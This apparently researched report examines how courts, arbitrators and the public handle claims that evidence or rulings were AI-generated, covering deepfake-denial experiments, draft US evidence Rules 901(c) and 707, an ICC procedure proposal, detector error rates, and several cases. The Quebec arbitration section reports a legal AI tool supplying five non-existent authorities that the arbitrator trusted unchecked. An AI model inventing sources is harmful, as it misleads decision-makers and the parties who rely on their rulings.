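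The effect of political loyalty is easier to see outside the laboratory. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines comments on a social media recording in which Sudan's army chief supposedly ordered soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Investigators found that AI had generated the recording. Most commenters distrusted it too, but only 10.3 percent of the comments mentioned AI. People tended to reject the recording because it clashed with their politics, and some who believed it was real rejected the poster's account of it instead. Those who distrusted the recording were often right that something was wrong with it, but their reasons would have led them to reject a genuine recording as well.

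A correction can change what people believe without changing their opinion of the person involved. In an experiment reported in PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, fact-checks made viewers less likely to think a fake video was real but didn't repair the politician's reputation. Dan found that fact-checks by journalists did reduce the harm, so the question isn't settled. Still, an institution that proves its document is genuine shouldn't assume that its critics will accept what the document says.

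### General doubt and better judgment

Warnings about AI fabrication are useful if they help people tell genuine documents from fakes, but they can also make people more suspicious of every document. An experiment that shows people only fakes can't distinguish these effects, because both lead participants to label more of the documents as fake.

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) uses a design that could. Its 136 participants each judged 20 photographs of the kind that people submit as legal evidence, ten authentic and ten made by AI. Call *H* the share of fakes that a participant calls fake, and *F* the share of genuine photographs that the same participant calls fake. Psychologists measure the ability to tell them apart by

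$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A person who guesses has equal *H* and *F*, and so a *d′* of zero.

Suppose someone correctly flags six of ten fakes and wrongly flags two of ten genuine photographs. After a warning, the same person flags eight fakes and four genuine photographs. Although the person caught two more fakes, they got 14 of the 20 photographs right both times, and *d′* stayed at 1.1. The warning only made them readier to say "fake". If they had instead flagged eight fakes and one genuine photograph after the warning, *d′* would have risen to 2.1, a real improvement.

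General doubt does more harm when fakes are rare. In the earlier invented example, 60 of 10,000 rulings contained a fabricated authority. If readers' suspicion rose as it did in the first case, they would catch 12 more of the faulty rulings and wrongly doubt 1,988 more of the sound ones.

On balance, the evidence suggests that warnings about misinformation make people more doubtful in general. Hameleers and Marquart cite an experiment by Freeze and colleagues (2021) in which misinformation warnings lowered the credibility of news articles whether or not the warnings were correct. Grohmann and colleagues cite other studies in which making people aware of misinformation reduced their trust in accurate information.

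Warnings don't reliably protect people from fakes either. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026), researchers told some participants beforehand that a video was fake and later asked them about the guilt of the person in it. Most still relied on what they had seen, including people who said they believed the warning. The framing of the task may explain part of this. *Can You Trust What You See?* doesn't measure the effect of a warning, because all its participants knew beforehand that some of the images might be AI-generated, so there was no unwarned group for comparison.

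A single false denial doesn't seem to cause much wider doubt. In the American experiments, denials had no clear effect on trust in the media compared with silence, and the German experiment found no difference between the deepfake claim and the apology. Trust was already low in the American samples, where 23 to 33 percent of people who read no denial said they trusted the media. None of these experiments repeated the same accusation week after week, which is closer to how people would encounter it in the news.

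### Would it work against a ruling, an audit or a safety report?

Rulings, audits and safety reports are text, which was easier to deny than a recording in the American experiments. But the text in those experiments was a short transcript with no publisher's name, and fewer than half of the readers fully accepted it even when the politician stayed silent. People who find a ruling on a court's website probably start with much less doubt, so the landlord would have to create the doubt.

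The landlord also knows less than the politicians appeared to. A politician was present when he did or did not make the remark, so his denial sounds like testimony. The landlord's claim about how the judge wrote her ruling doesn't, because he wasn't in her office. A company that disputes an evaluation of its own product is in a stronger position than the landlord, because it knows the product well and may have seen how the evaluators worked.

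Anyone can look up a published ruling, and the experiments give some reason to think that this helps. In one, some participants read the "hard to know" denial and then a short statement from a non-partisan fact-checking organization confirming that the politician had made the comments. The denial alone raised support by 0.08 standard deviations, but there was no gain when the fact-check followed. This is a weak test because the original gain was only borderline, but a court can issue a similar statement in an afternoon. Leaving the checking to readers would be unwise, since fewer than 2 percent of participants clicked when the researchers offered them links at the end on how to spot fake news and deepfakes.

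An appeal to loyalty works only for someone with loyal supporters. A landlord in a $3,400 dispute may have a few friends to persuade, but the court can enforce its order without their approval. A popular politician who loses a lawsuit has millions of supporters, and a well-liked technology company has customers and investors who would be glad to hear that a critical safety report was an AI error. Audits and safety reports are also more vulnerable than rulings because many aren't binding and achieve something only if a board, a legislature or the public acts on them, so the accusation succeeds if those readers do nothing.

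Even then, saying something in a survey is easier than acting on it. In the American experiments, willingness to donate changed less than willingness to support, defend or vote for the politician. The effects might also fade, or reverse when the facts come out. Coombs, Holladay and Claeys (2016), in *Debunking the myth of denial’s effectiveness in crisis communication*, object to studies of corporate denial that leave out what happens when somebody later formally determines who was responsible. When the landlord denies a ruling, the formal determination has already been made. That should make the denial harder to sustain, unless the audience has begun to distrust the body that issued the ruling. According to the National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts*, a recent survey found that the American public already worries that AI will harm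 the courts.

People sometimes blame AI for reasons other than persuasion. Dashti observes that in an international trial, a claim that evidence is synthetic can have procedural value even if the judges never accept it. Similarly, a landlord who expects to lose an appeal may still want the extra months it provides.

### An experiment that would test it

The TRUE project studies how judges, lawyers and jurors react when somebody calls real evidence fake. The Academy of Social Sciences' *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* describes the project as a combination of linguistics, psychology and law. The project looks at footage that ordinary people record. A test of the landlord's accusation would instead need a written decision from a named institution.

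Researchers could give participants the deposit ruling in two versions, one sound and one in which the second appeal decision does not exist. Participants would then read one of four responses from the landlord:

- no comment
- "The judge got it wrong."
- "AI makes things up, so this ruling cannot be trusted."
- "The second decision cited on page 4 does not exist."

Some participants would also get a link to a mock database of law reports, and others would get a short statement from the court saying it had issued the ruling and checked the citations. With the faulty version, that statement would be false, as such assurances sometimes are. The researchers would ask how likely the ruling is to contain an invented source and whether the landlord should pay. They would also record who followed the link.

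Comparing the second and third responses would show what blaming AI adds to an ordinary complaint. If the third response raised suspicion of both versions equally, it would be spreading general doubt. The fourth is true of only one version, so it would show whether people check a specific claim or just believe it. Repeating the experiment with an audit of a city government, or a safety report on a well-known company's AI model, would test the loyalty route, because some participants would already like or dislike the target.

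The experiment would have to be large. With about 400 people per group, it would detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five. If blaming AI adds only 0.06 standard deviations to the effect of a plain denial, the gap that Schiff and colleagues measured for misinformation, detecting it at the same rate would take about 4,400 people per group.

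## What must a challenger show before a court investigates?

Suppose the landlord still refuses to pay, and the tenant asks a court in another county to enforce the order. The landlord now has to persuade a judge instead of the neighbours, but the tenant must first show that the six pages really are a ruling of the small-claims court. This step is called authentication, and American law makes it easy.

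### How American courts authenticate evidence

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), a party offering an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item is what the party claims. The judge doesn't have to be convinced that it is. Rule 901(b) lists ways to do this, such as testimony from a witness with knowledge or proof that a public office keeps the document on file. The federal rules bind only federal courts, but most states have close copies, and small-claims courts tend to be more relaxed.

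Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most questions about whether the jury may hear evidence, using a more-likely-than-not standard. Authenticity usually falls under Rule 104(b), which covers evidence that matters only if some other fact is true. For example, a recorded threat matters only if the voice is the defendant's. If the judge finds that a reasonable jury could conclude that it is, the jury hears the recording and decides for itself. A judge who thinks there is only a 40 percent chance that a recording is genuine should therefore normally still let the jury hear it.

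Under Rule 902, some documents need no witness or other proof of where they came from. These include documents that bear the seal and signature of a public office, and copies of public records that their custodian has certified. The drafters reasoned that forging an official document is a crime and fairly easy to detect. The tenant can get a certified copy of the ruling from the clerk, usually for a few dollars. The landlord may still argue that the certificate is forged, but would need some evidence.

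In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), three legal scholars object that this system assumes people can tell genuine media from synthetic media. That is a serious problem for recordings but matters much less for court rulings, which a clerk can check against the court's file.

### Early claims that genuine recordings were fake

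Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed on Autopilot. In *Huang v. Tesla*, his family wanted to use a video of a 2016 interview in which Elon Musk praised the safety of the company's cars. Tesla's lawyers would neither confirm nor deny that the video was genuine. They argued that Musk, like many famous people, was a frequent target of deepfakes, but they pointed to nothing wrong with this particular video. In April 2023 the California judge, Evette Pennypacker, called the argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people say what they liked in public and then disown it. She tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath for up to three hours. Tesla settled the case in 2024.

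Guy Reffitt and Joshua Doolin, who were charged over the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, suggested that AI might have created or altered video of them there. Courts convicted both. Their cases were poorly suited to this argument because many people had filmed the same crowd from different angles, and Reffitt's son testified against him.

Later courts have mostly reacted in the same way. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, collected recent examples for its May meeting. In *State v. Amyda*, a man on trial in Iowa for sexual abuse said a video of the abuse might be a deepfake. The appeals court dismissed this as speculation because he pointed to no evidence for it. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, by the Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), describes an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*. The judge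 accepted that deepfakes exist and are improving, but rejected unsupported claims that somebody had manipulated police body-camera footage.

A court can investigate a specific claim and still reject it. In *DeMissie v. Ford*, a Nevada case on the committee's list, a man suing a casino said a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's surveillance video was a sign of tampering. The police and the casino's owner responded with a sworn declaration and a forensic analyst's report, and the judge watched the footage and found no alteration.

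New York's highest court reached the opposite result in February 2026 in *Matter of M.S.*, a case about videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. The court held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. Furniture in them matched the real room, but the majority thought such matches less reassuring now that forgers can build fakes from real footage. It also noted that someone who had held the videos was good with technology. Judge Singas, dissenting, thought the deepfake claim baseless and asked what kind of expert a party would now need whenever an opponent "cries 'deepfake'". If lower courts read the decision as she does, an objection like the landlord's would work against recordings in New York.

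### Draft Rule 901(c) on alleged deepfakes

Singas contrasted the majority's approach with draft Rule 901(c), which the federal committee has been developing as part of its work on deepfakes since 2023. Under the draft, a challenger who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item must present evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it did. If the challenger does so, the judge may admit the item only if the party offering it shows that it is more likely than not authentic. A judge who thinks a recording is 40 percent likely to be genuine would then have to exclude it. If the challenger offers no evidence of fabrication, the ordinary low threshold still applies and the jury hears the recording.

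Some familiar kinds of proof would not meet the higher standard. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a federal case in Virginia, one party said that a recorded phone call was a deepfake, and the judge accepted the recording because a witness recognized the voice. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains in its draft note that such testimony would not ordinarily be enough, because a good fake can fool people who know the speaker.

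In September the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, proposed a list of facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, counts eight, including inconsistent timestamps, a missing original file and the proponent's known use of generative AI tools. At most two concern what a person can see or hear in the evidence, and the rest concern the file's history and the circumstances around it.

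The draft also covers text and documents that Rule 902 would otherwise admit without a witness. A landlord who found no such case on the court's docket could therefore make the tenant prove that even a certified copy is genuine. A general claim that AI makes things up would not be enough.

A jury might still hear that nothing can be trusted any more, and the draft leaves that problem to existing powers. The committee's note cites *United States v. Peterson* (2019), in which an appeals court approved a judge's refusal to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a federal judge in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after its lawyer told the jury, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Mitchell writes for the Berkeley Technology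 Law Journal that professional conduct rules already forbid lawyers to raise a frivolous deepfake defence. Those rules wouldn't apply to a landlord who appears without a lawyer.

The Iowa court in *Amyda* ignored an unsupported claim just as Rule 901(c) would require, which suggests that courts don't need a new rule. Riana Pfefferkorn takes a similar view, pointing out that courts were dealing with faked double-exposure photographs in the 1860s (Starling Lab, 2026). The law professor Ed Cheng argues that if deepfakes become common, jurors will trust recordings less. Capra replies convincingly, in his memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, that jurors would then trust genuine recordings less too.

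Capra is less convincing when he argues that judges will spot deepfakes better than jurors because judges see more of them. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal trial and bankruptcy judges. Of the 931 who replied, only 15 had met a deepfake challenge, and ten of those had met just one. Most respondents favoured a rule anyway, according to Capra. The survey counted challenges, though, so it would miss any fake that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings helped to get someone indicted. It reached the committee only because a judge mentioned it in a survey response. (Nobody has established that AI made those recordings.)

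The committee has still not approved Rule 901(c). In May 2026 it put off the decision until the autumn, and on October 15 it heard from a panel of experts in Boston. OpenAI's policy counsel, Shira Anderson, said she doubted there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. Capra had calculated that a rule published for comment in spring 2026 could take effect in December 2028 at the earliest, so a rule published a year later would probably not take effect until late 2029. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project.

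### Proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

Suppose instead that the landlord offers a printout from an AI detector that rates the ruling 92 percent likely to be machine-written. Nobody doubts the printout is genuine, but the detector may be unreliable. If an expert witness offered the same opinion, Rule 702 would require sufficient facts and reliable methods, properly applied. Proposed Rule 707 would hold a machine's output to the same standard when no expert presents it. The version Law360 quoted exempts basic scientific instruments.

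The proposal drew more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* sets out the main argument for it, that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony and should be subject to the same safeguards. The committee's papers also include a letter of support from a federal public defender.

Opponents of proposed Rule 707 disagree about what is wrong with it. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) objects instead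 that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony. One fear was that parties would start offering AI output with no human expert to question. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, identifies a smaller gap in American evidence rules. He argues in the abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that the rules can mostly handle AI, but that none directly stops an ordinary witness from testifying about what ChatGPT concluded. The landlord might try to testify, "I asked ChatGPT, and it told me a machine wrote this ruling." A judge could still exclude that testimony on general grounds, such as the risk of misleading a jury.

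In its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules recommended no action on Rule 707 for now. It had revised the text and planned to study it further alongside deepfakes. The October meeting was to consider whether Rule 707 or a deepfake rule is necessary, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

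### Why these rules don't settle who wrote a ruling

Suppose that the landlord accepts the certified copy but says that a chatbot wrote the ruling. Challenging the document's authenticity won't help the landlord, because the small-claims court did issue it. Draft Rule 901(c) doesn't help either. It mentions items that generative AI fabricated "in part", but the draft note defines a deepfake as an inauthentic item, and a ruling that the judge signed and the court issued is authentic even if a chatbot drafted every sentence. Nor does Rule 707 help, since the tenant is offering the ruling as a court's order, not as a machine's expert opinion.

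The landlord instead faces the presumption of regularity. In *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926), the Supreme Court held that courts presume officials have properly carried out their duties unless there is clear evidence to the contrary. The word "properly" matters here. Proof that the judge used a chatbot to find cases wouldn't rebut the presumption if judges may use chatbots for that. The landlord would need clear evidence of improper use, such as letting the chatbot decide who won. (The presumption protects public officials, so a private auditing firm can't rely on it.)

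That evidence is hard to get, because courts also restrict questions about how officials reached their decisions. The leading case, *United States v. Morgan* (1941), arose from a long dispute over livestock agents' fees at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936, the Supreme Court had held in the same dispute that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the responsible official must actually consider the evidence, though subordinates could sift and analyse it first. The agents' lawyers later questioned the Secretary of Agriculture at length about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. In 1941 the Court said that they should never have been allowed to do so, and compared the secretary to a judge, whom nobody may question in that way.

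The *Morgan* cases are a rough guide to AI assistance. If a judge has a chatbot summarize the lease and the photographs, then reads them and decides, that resembles what the 1936 decision allowed. But a judge who signs the chatbot's conclusion without looking at the evidence has not "heard" the case. The comparison is imperfect because, unlike a chatbot, a human subordinate can explain a summary under oath and lose a job over a dishonest one.

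The protection is weaker when officials made no findings at the time of the decision, as *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971) shows. The Secretary of Transportation had approved federal money for a six-lane highway through a park in Memphis, although the law forbade this if there was a feasible and prudent alternative. He made no formal findings. The Supreme Court applied the presumption of regularity but still required a searching review of the record he had when he decided. Explanations written later for the lawsuit were not enough. The Court said a challenger needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour before questioning officials about their reasoning if they made findings at the time, but that without findings, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision.

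*Overton Park* concerned government agencies, and judges have at least as much protection from questioning. Since the small-claims judge gave six pages of reasons, the landlord would have little hope of questioning her. Challengers sometimes succeed against agencies. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court looked beyond the official explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census and, partly because of internal documents, found that explanation contrived.

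It is less clear whether a question about software counts as a question about reasoning. In *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), the Supreme Court refused to let a judge's testimony about his own thinking undermine his judgment, but it distinguished such thoughts from "open and tangible facts". The existence of a chat log seems to be a tangible fact, but what the judge typed into it may be closer to a private conversation with a law clerk, which courts usually protect. A sensible compromise would let a party with specific evidence ask whether AI decided the case, without giving that party access to the whole log.

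These limits prevent an inquiry into the judge every time a party loses. They also make a false accusation hard to disprove publicly unless the judge volunteers an explanation. A landlord who has found an invented case in the ruling would do better to appeal on that ground.

### A three-stage proposal for the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court relies heavily on videos from war zones, which rarely come with a clerk's certificate. No chamber of the court has yet decided a fully argued claim that such evidence was synthetic. In November 2026 Dashti proposed a three-stage procedure and worked through how it might apply to the videos behind the court's 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander accused of executions.

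The prosecution would first make a baseline showing of where a video came from, who preserved it and what supports its date and location. It would also disclose any signs of AI generation or editing that it knew of, and any C2PA record, which is a signed account of a file's origin and changes. A 2017 video's lack of such a record would not count for or against it. The showing should be fuller for a decisive recording than for background footage. An unbroken chain of custody can show that nobody changed the file after investigators collected it, but not that the file was genuine when it was first uploaded.

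The defence would then have to give a specific, concrete reason to doubt this video. A documented detector alert about a particular face or stretch of audio could be enough, but an unsupported screenshot of a detector's score could not.

Ali's tests of image detectors show that the strength of an alert as evidence depends on the detector. One detector flagged 85 percent of AI images and 16.8 percent of genuine photographs, so an alert was about five times as likely for a fake. Another flagged 79.1 percent of AI images and 5.5 percent of genuine photographs, so an alert was about 14 times as likely for a fake. OpenAI's watermark check raised no false alarms on 200 genuine photographs but found a watermark in only 36 of 200 AI images, partly because some of the images predated OpenAI's watermarking. A detected watermark is therefore strong evidence that AI made an image, but the lack of one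 is weak evidence that it didn't.

If an objection is specific enough, Dashti wants the judges to respond in proportion to the doubt it raises. They might order the prosecution to hand over the original file, hear limited expert evidence or look for corroboration. They would exclude the video only in exceptional cases, and giving it less weight would often be enough. Dashti also wants the judges to state what the objection affects, so that a dispute about disclosure doesn't become a general argument about whether video can be trusted.

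### Does the threshold shift the burden onto the accused?

One objection is that an accused person should not have to explain anything. The court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, puts the burden of proof on the prosecution and forbids "any reversal of the burden of proof or any onus of rebuttal". If defendants must find a flaw in a video before the judges will examine it closely, they seem to be doing part of the prosecution's work.

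Dashti gives four replies. The threshold decides only whether the judges will look more closely at one item, not whether anyone is guilty. It requires a reason, not proof. A defendant who fails to meet it can still cross-examine witnesses and argue that the video deserves little weight. The threshold also applies equally to a prosecutor who calls defence evidence synthetic. The court's Rule 79 already requires defendants to give notice of an alibi, and that doesn't require them to prove their innocence.

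These replies work if the threshold stays low. The alibi comparison is weak, though, because defendants know where they were but may know nothing about how a stranger's video reached the prosecution. Dashti accepts that the comparison is limited, and that requiring defendants to produce expert evidence before being heard would come close to what the treaty forbids. If the prosecution holds the original file, the judges should consider ordering disclosure before rejecting an objection as too vague.

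*United States v. Martinez*, another case in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, shows what can happen without that safeguard. The defendant claimed that wiretap recordings were altered or AI-generated and asked to inspect the original recording equipment. The judge refused, reasoning that the government could authenticate the recordings and that the defendant could make his argument to the jury. An inspection might have found nothing, but a challenger who can't inspect the source will struggle to raise more than a general suspicion.

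The American draft would require more from an objector than the proposal for The Hague would. Once the objector succeeds, it would also require more from the other side.

| | What the objector must show | What the party offering the item must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 today | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| Draft Rule 901(c) | Enough for a reasonable person to find AI fabrication | If the objector succeeds, that it is more likely than not authentic |
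| Dashti's proposal | A concrete reason for doubt, without proof | A baseline account of its origin, then whatever the judges' review requires |

The threshold also affects who pays. A party can call a recording a deepfake for free, but answering that claim can require original files, platform records and a forensic expert. In *DeMissie*, the police, the casino's owner and the judge had to do work because of one jolt in a video. If a bare claim were enough to trigger an investigation, a party could impose that expense for every recording in a trial, and some genuine evidence would go unused because nobody could afford to defend it. Dashti notes that victims' representatives, local journalists and civil society groups are among those least able to pay.

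Too high a threshold also hurts poor parties. A defence team without an expert or the original file may be unable to expose a fake, and the judge may not be able to help. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California judge identified two video exhibits as deepfakes, partly from the robotic speech and mismatched lip movements in both, and dismissed the plaintiffs' case. The judge remained suspicious of their other evidence but said the court lacked the time, funding and technical expertise to examine it.

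## What happened when losing parties said a judge or arbitrator had used AI?

Of four losing parties who recently accused the person deciding their case of relying on AI, only one got the decision overturned for that reason. That party proved that every legal authority behind the decision was fictitious. Two others had weaker evidence, and one of them also went to a court that had no power to hear the case. The fourth found a fake case in the judgment against him, but the appeal judges thought the result was right.

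### Greenspan v. Musk

Aaron Greenspan, who runs the legal documents website PlainSite, sued Elon Musk and others in San Francisco for defamation and securities fraud. The defendants filed an anti-SLAPP motion, which in California asks a judge for early dismissal of claims that target protected speech. Greenspan objected that the motion was late. On November 13, 2025, Judge Joseph Quinn accepted it anyway, dismissed most of the claims and ordered Greenspan to pay the defendants' legal fees, according to The Star's *Man who lost key motion in Elon Musk suit*.

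Quinn held that the law let him hear such a motion at any time. In a handwritten insert, he added that an amended motion can count as filed on the date of the original if the original was in "substantial compliance" with the rules, and cited a 2020 appeal decision, *Jones v. Goodman*. The court in *Jones* had held the opposite, and Quinn had mistaken its summary of an argument for its ruling. Above the Law's *Court's Latest Order In Elon Musk Case Includes Pretty Glaring Hallucination* (2025) pointed out that the losing side had made this argument and that the judges, after summarizing it, had called it "not well taken".

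Joe Patrice, who wrote the article, thought this looked like AI because language models often confuse an argument that a court describes with one that it accepts. He conceded that a judge or clerk could have made the mistake unaided. A misdescribed case is weak evidence of AI use. Patrice also believed the insert contained an invented quotation, which would be stronger evidence. But the part of Greenspan's brief that the article reproduces mentions only one quotation by the court, the phrase "substantial compliance", which does appear in *Jones*. On that reading, Quinn got the case backwards but did not invent a quotation.

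Days after the article appeared, Quinn filed an amended order that crossed out the *Jones* passage but kept the same result. That is defensible, because his discretion to hear a late motion did not depend on *Jones*. Greenspan could still fairly wonder whether the judge had reconsidered the outcome or had only deleted a bad reason for it.

In December Greenspan asked Quinn to reconsider, alleging further errors, including invalid citations, references to non-existent pages and fabricated quotations. *Musk Defendants* (2026), from the legal news service Mealey's, reports that the defendants called his theory a "hallucination conspiracy" and blamed scrivener's errors (slips in copying or typing). Quinn refused, saying the mistakes came from scrivener's errors and a misreading of precedent, not AI, according to Mealey's in *Judge Dispels Man's Claim That AI Generated Musk-Tesla Opinion* (2026).

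Misreading is a good explanation for the *Jones* passage. Among the other errors, copying slips could explain a garbled page number, but they are unlikely to explain a quoted sentence that isn't in the original.

Greenspan's challenge on accuracy partly worked, since the judge removed the passage. His challenge on authorship failed and may have been a tactical mistake, because it gave the defendants a theory to ridicule when they might otherwise have had to spend more of their reply on the errors.

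### LaPaglia v. Valve

The next accusation concerned an arbitration, a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision. A man named LaPaglia lost to Valve, the company behind the Steam game store, and asked a federal court in California to cancel the 27-page award. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* reproduces part of his petition, in which he said the arbitrator had stated facts that neither side had put in evidence, without giving a source. One was that the gaming platform Roblox was doing well with mature content such as horror.

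A law clerk working for LaPaglia's lawyer then asked ChatGPT whether a human or an AI had written the Roblox paragraph. According to ChatGPT's reply, the paragraph's awkward phrasing, redundancy, incoherence and overgeneralizations suggested AI.

This proves very little. ChatGPT had no access to the arbitrator's drafts or to a record of what other people had generated with AI, so it could go only by the paragraph's style, which is the weakest sign of AI use. The clerk also ran no comparison, though it would have been simple to ask the same question about paragraphs from awards that this arbitrator, or others, had written before ChatGPT existed. If ChatGPT had labeled many of those machine-written too, its answer about the Roblox paragraph would be worthless.

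The uncited facts are better evidence, though mainly that the arbitrator went outside the record rather than that he used AI. If nobody had mentioned horror games on Roblox, the parties had no chance to respond to that material. That is a fair complaint whether he got it from a chatbot, a magazine or his own memory. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* describes a similar problem under English law, where arbitrators may breach their duty of fairness if they bring fabricated authorities into an award without letting the parties address them. The challenger must also show that the result might well have been different otherwise.

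It's harder to say whether the facts came from AI. The arbitrator's remark about Roblox may have been true. LaPaglia's lawyers wrote that Roblox is a children's game with no horror elements, but players have built popular horror games on it, such as *Doors*. The arbitrator also wrote that Sony and Microsoft had partnered on cloud gaming "just last year", which was several years out of date, since the companies announced the partnership in May 2019. Either a language model trained on old articles or a person copying from an old article could have made that mistake.

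Valve replied that the ChatGPT exchange was LaPaglia's only evidence, but this ignored the uncited facts. Valve also revealed that another arbitrator had recently sanctioned the lawyer who had represented LaPaglia in the arbitration, for a letter full of AI-fabricated citations. It said the new petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 Virginia case that did not contain it.

The blog traced the quotation to what seems to be an annotation printed with the case in an old volume, and found the text on a legal AI company's website. The words were real, but the petition had attributed them to the wrong source. Someone may have found them with AI, but a person browsing the website could have made the same mistake.

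Judge Ruth Bermudez Montenegro dismissed the case without deciding whether the arbitrator had used AI or whether that would have been a reason to cancel the award. Federal courts can hear this kind of dispute between citizens of different states only if more than $75,000 is at stake, and she found that it wasn't.

### AI detectors as proof

A purpose-built AI detector would have been only slightly better than the chatbot LaPaglia's side used. Many text detectors measure how predictable the wording is, because language models tend to choose likely words. Legal writing is also predictable, because judges repeat standard tests from earlier cases, copy the wording of statutes and use the same phrases to open and close their rulings. A detector may therefore flag a ruling as AI-written just because its wording is conventional.

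How often a detector wrongly flags human work depends on the tool and the material. Ali's false-alarm rates for image detectors can't be applied to text, and a rate measured on student essays can't be applied to judgments. A party that uses a detector to challenge a ruling should know how often the detector flags rulings that people certainly wrote, such as those the same court issued before 2022.

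Even a low false-alarm rate is a problem if the challenger can test many passages and report only the worst. Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 2 percent of human-written paragraphs, and that an award has 100 paragraphs, all written by a person. If the errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

A challenger who presents that one paragraph, without mentioning the other 99, has shown almost nothing. (The 2 percent is invented for the example.)

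An authorship challenge is about who decided the case, and even a perfect AI detector would provide only indirect evidence of that, because it classifies only the wording. If a judge decided a case, dictated her reasons and had a chatbot tidy the prose, the detector would correctly classify the text as machine-written, although she had made the decision. Another judge might ask a chatbot who should win and then write up its answer in his own words, and the detector would correctly classify that text as human-written.

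### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The successful challenge came from Quebec. Osman, a company that houses adults in need of care, claimed C$1,225,000 from a public health authority for beds that were available but not paid for during a period of about two years. Under a national agreement, it had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, but the care providers' association, ARIHQ, did not send the notice until August 2024. On August 8, 2025, after a half-day hearing, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

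Osman and the association asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. They first argued that a contract can't shorten the legal time limit for suing. Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026) because Quebec courts may not review the merits of an arbitration, and even a clear legal error is not enough to annul an award. He added that the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a comparable notice requirement, so Jeanniot's conclusion was not contrary to public policy.

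Their other argument was that Jeanniot had not followed the agreed procedure, because he had delegated part of his decision to AI. To support his legal reasoning he had cited five sources:

- a 2016 article that nobody could find
- three court decisions that did not exist, whose reference numbers led to unrelated cases
- an arbitration award that Quebec's legal publisher, SOQUIJ, confirmed did not exist

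A real decision had a reference similar to the last one. It involved a 30-day time limit set by the Labour Code, but Jeanniot had cited his source for a limit set by contract.

The health authority argued that without expert evidence the court should not conclude that the sources were fake or that Jeanniot had used AI. Sheehan disagreed because the standard of proof in a civil case is the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, and anyone could see that the reference numbers led elsewhere. The other sources appeared only where Jeanniot summarized the parties' arguments, so none supported his own analysis. Sheehan concluded that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and failed to review the result. On April 22, 2026, Sheehan annulled the award and told the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

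### Did AI decide the Quebec case?

Five fictitious sources are strong evidence that Jeanniot used AI and didn't check its output, but weaker evidence that AI decided the case. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told the trade publication Global Arbitration Review that he had drafted the award himself from his own view of the facts and the contract. He said he then asked a legal AI tool to add more authorities, without meaning to change the reasoning, and trusted the results without checking them.

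If this account is true, a perfect AI detector would have rated much of the award as human writing and missed what was wrong with it. But the account doesn't fit the award very well. Jeanniot said he wanted additional authorities, yet his analysis contained no genuine ones for the tool to add to. Several paragraphs also described what the fictitious courts had held, so the tool seems to have contributed more than footnotes.

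Sheehan's ruling is still reasonable if Jeanniot's account is accurate. Sheehan quoted the Court of Appeal's observation that people who decide cases often discover that a first impression is wrong when they try to give reasons for it. An arbitrator who reaches a conclusion and then asks for sources to support it is less likely to discover such a mistake. A real search might have turned up decisions against the arbitrator's conclusion, and Sheehan thought that proper checking could have led the arbitrator to reconsider. That supports annulment without any finding that the tool chose the winner, and it would have been a sounder basis than the broad statement that the arbitrator had delegated his authority.

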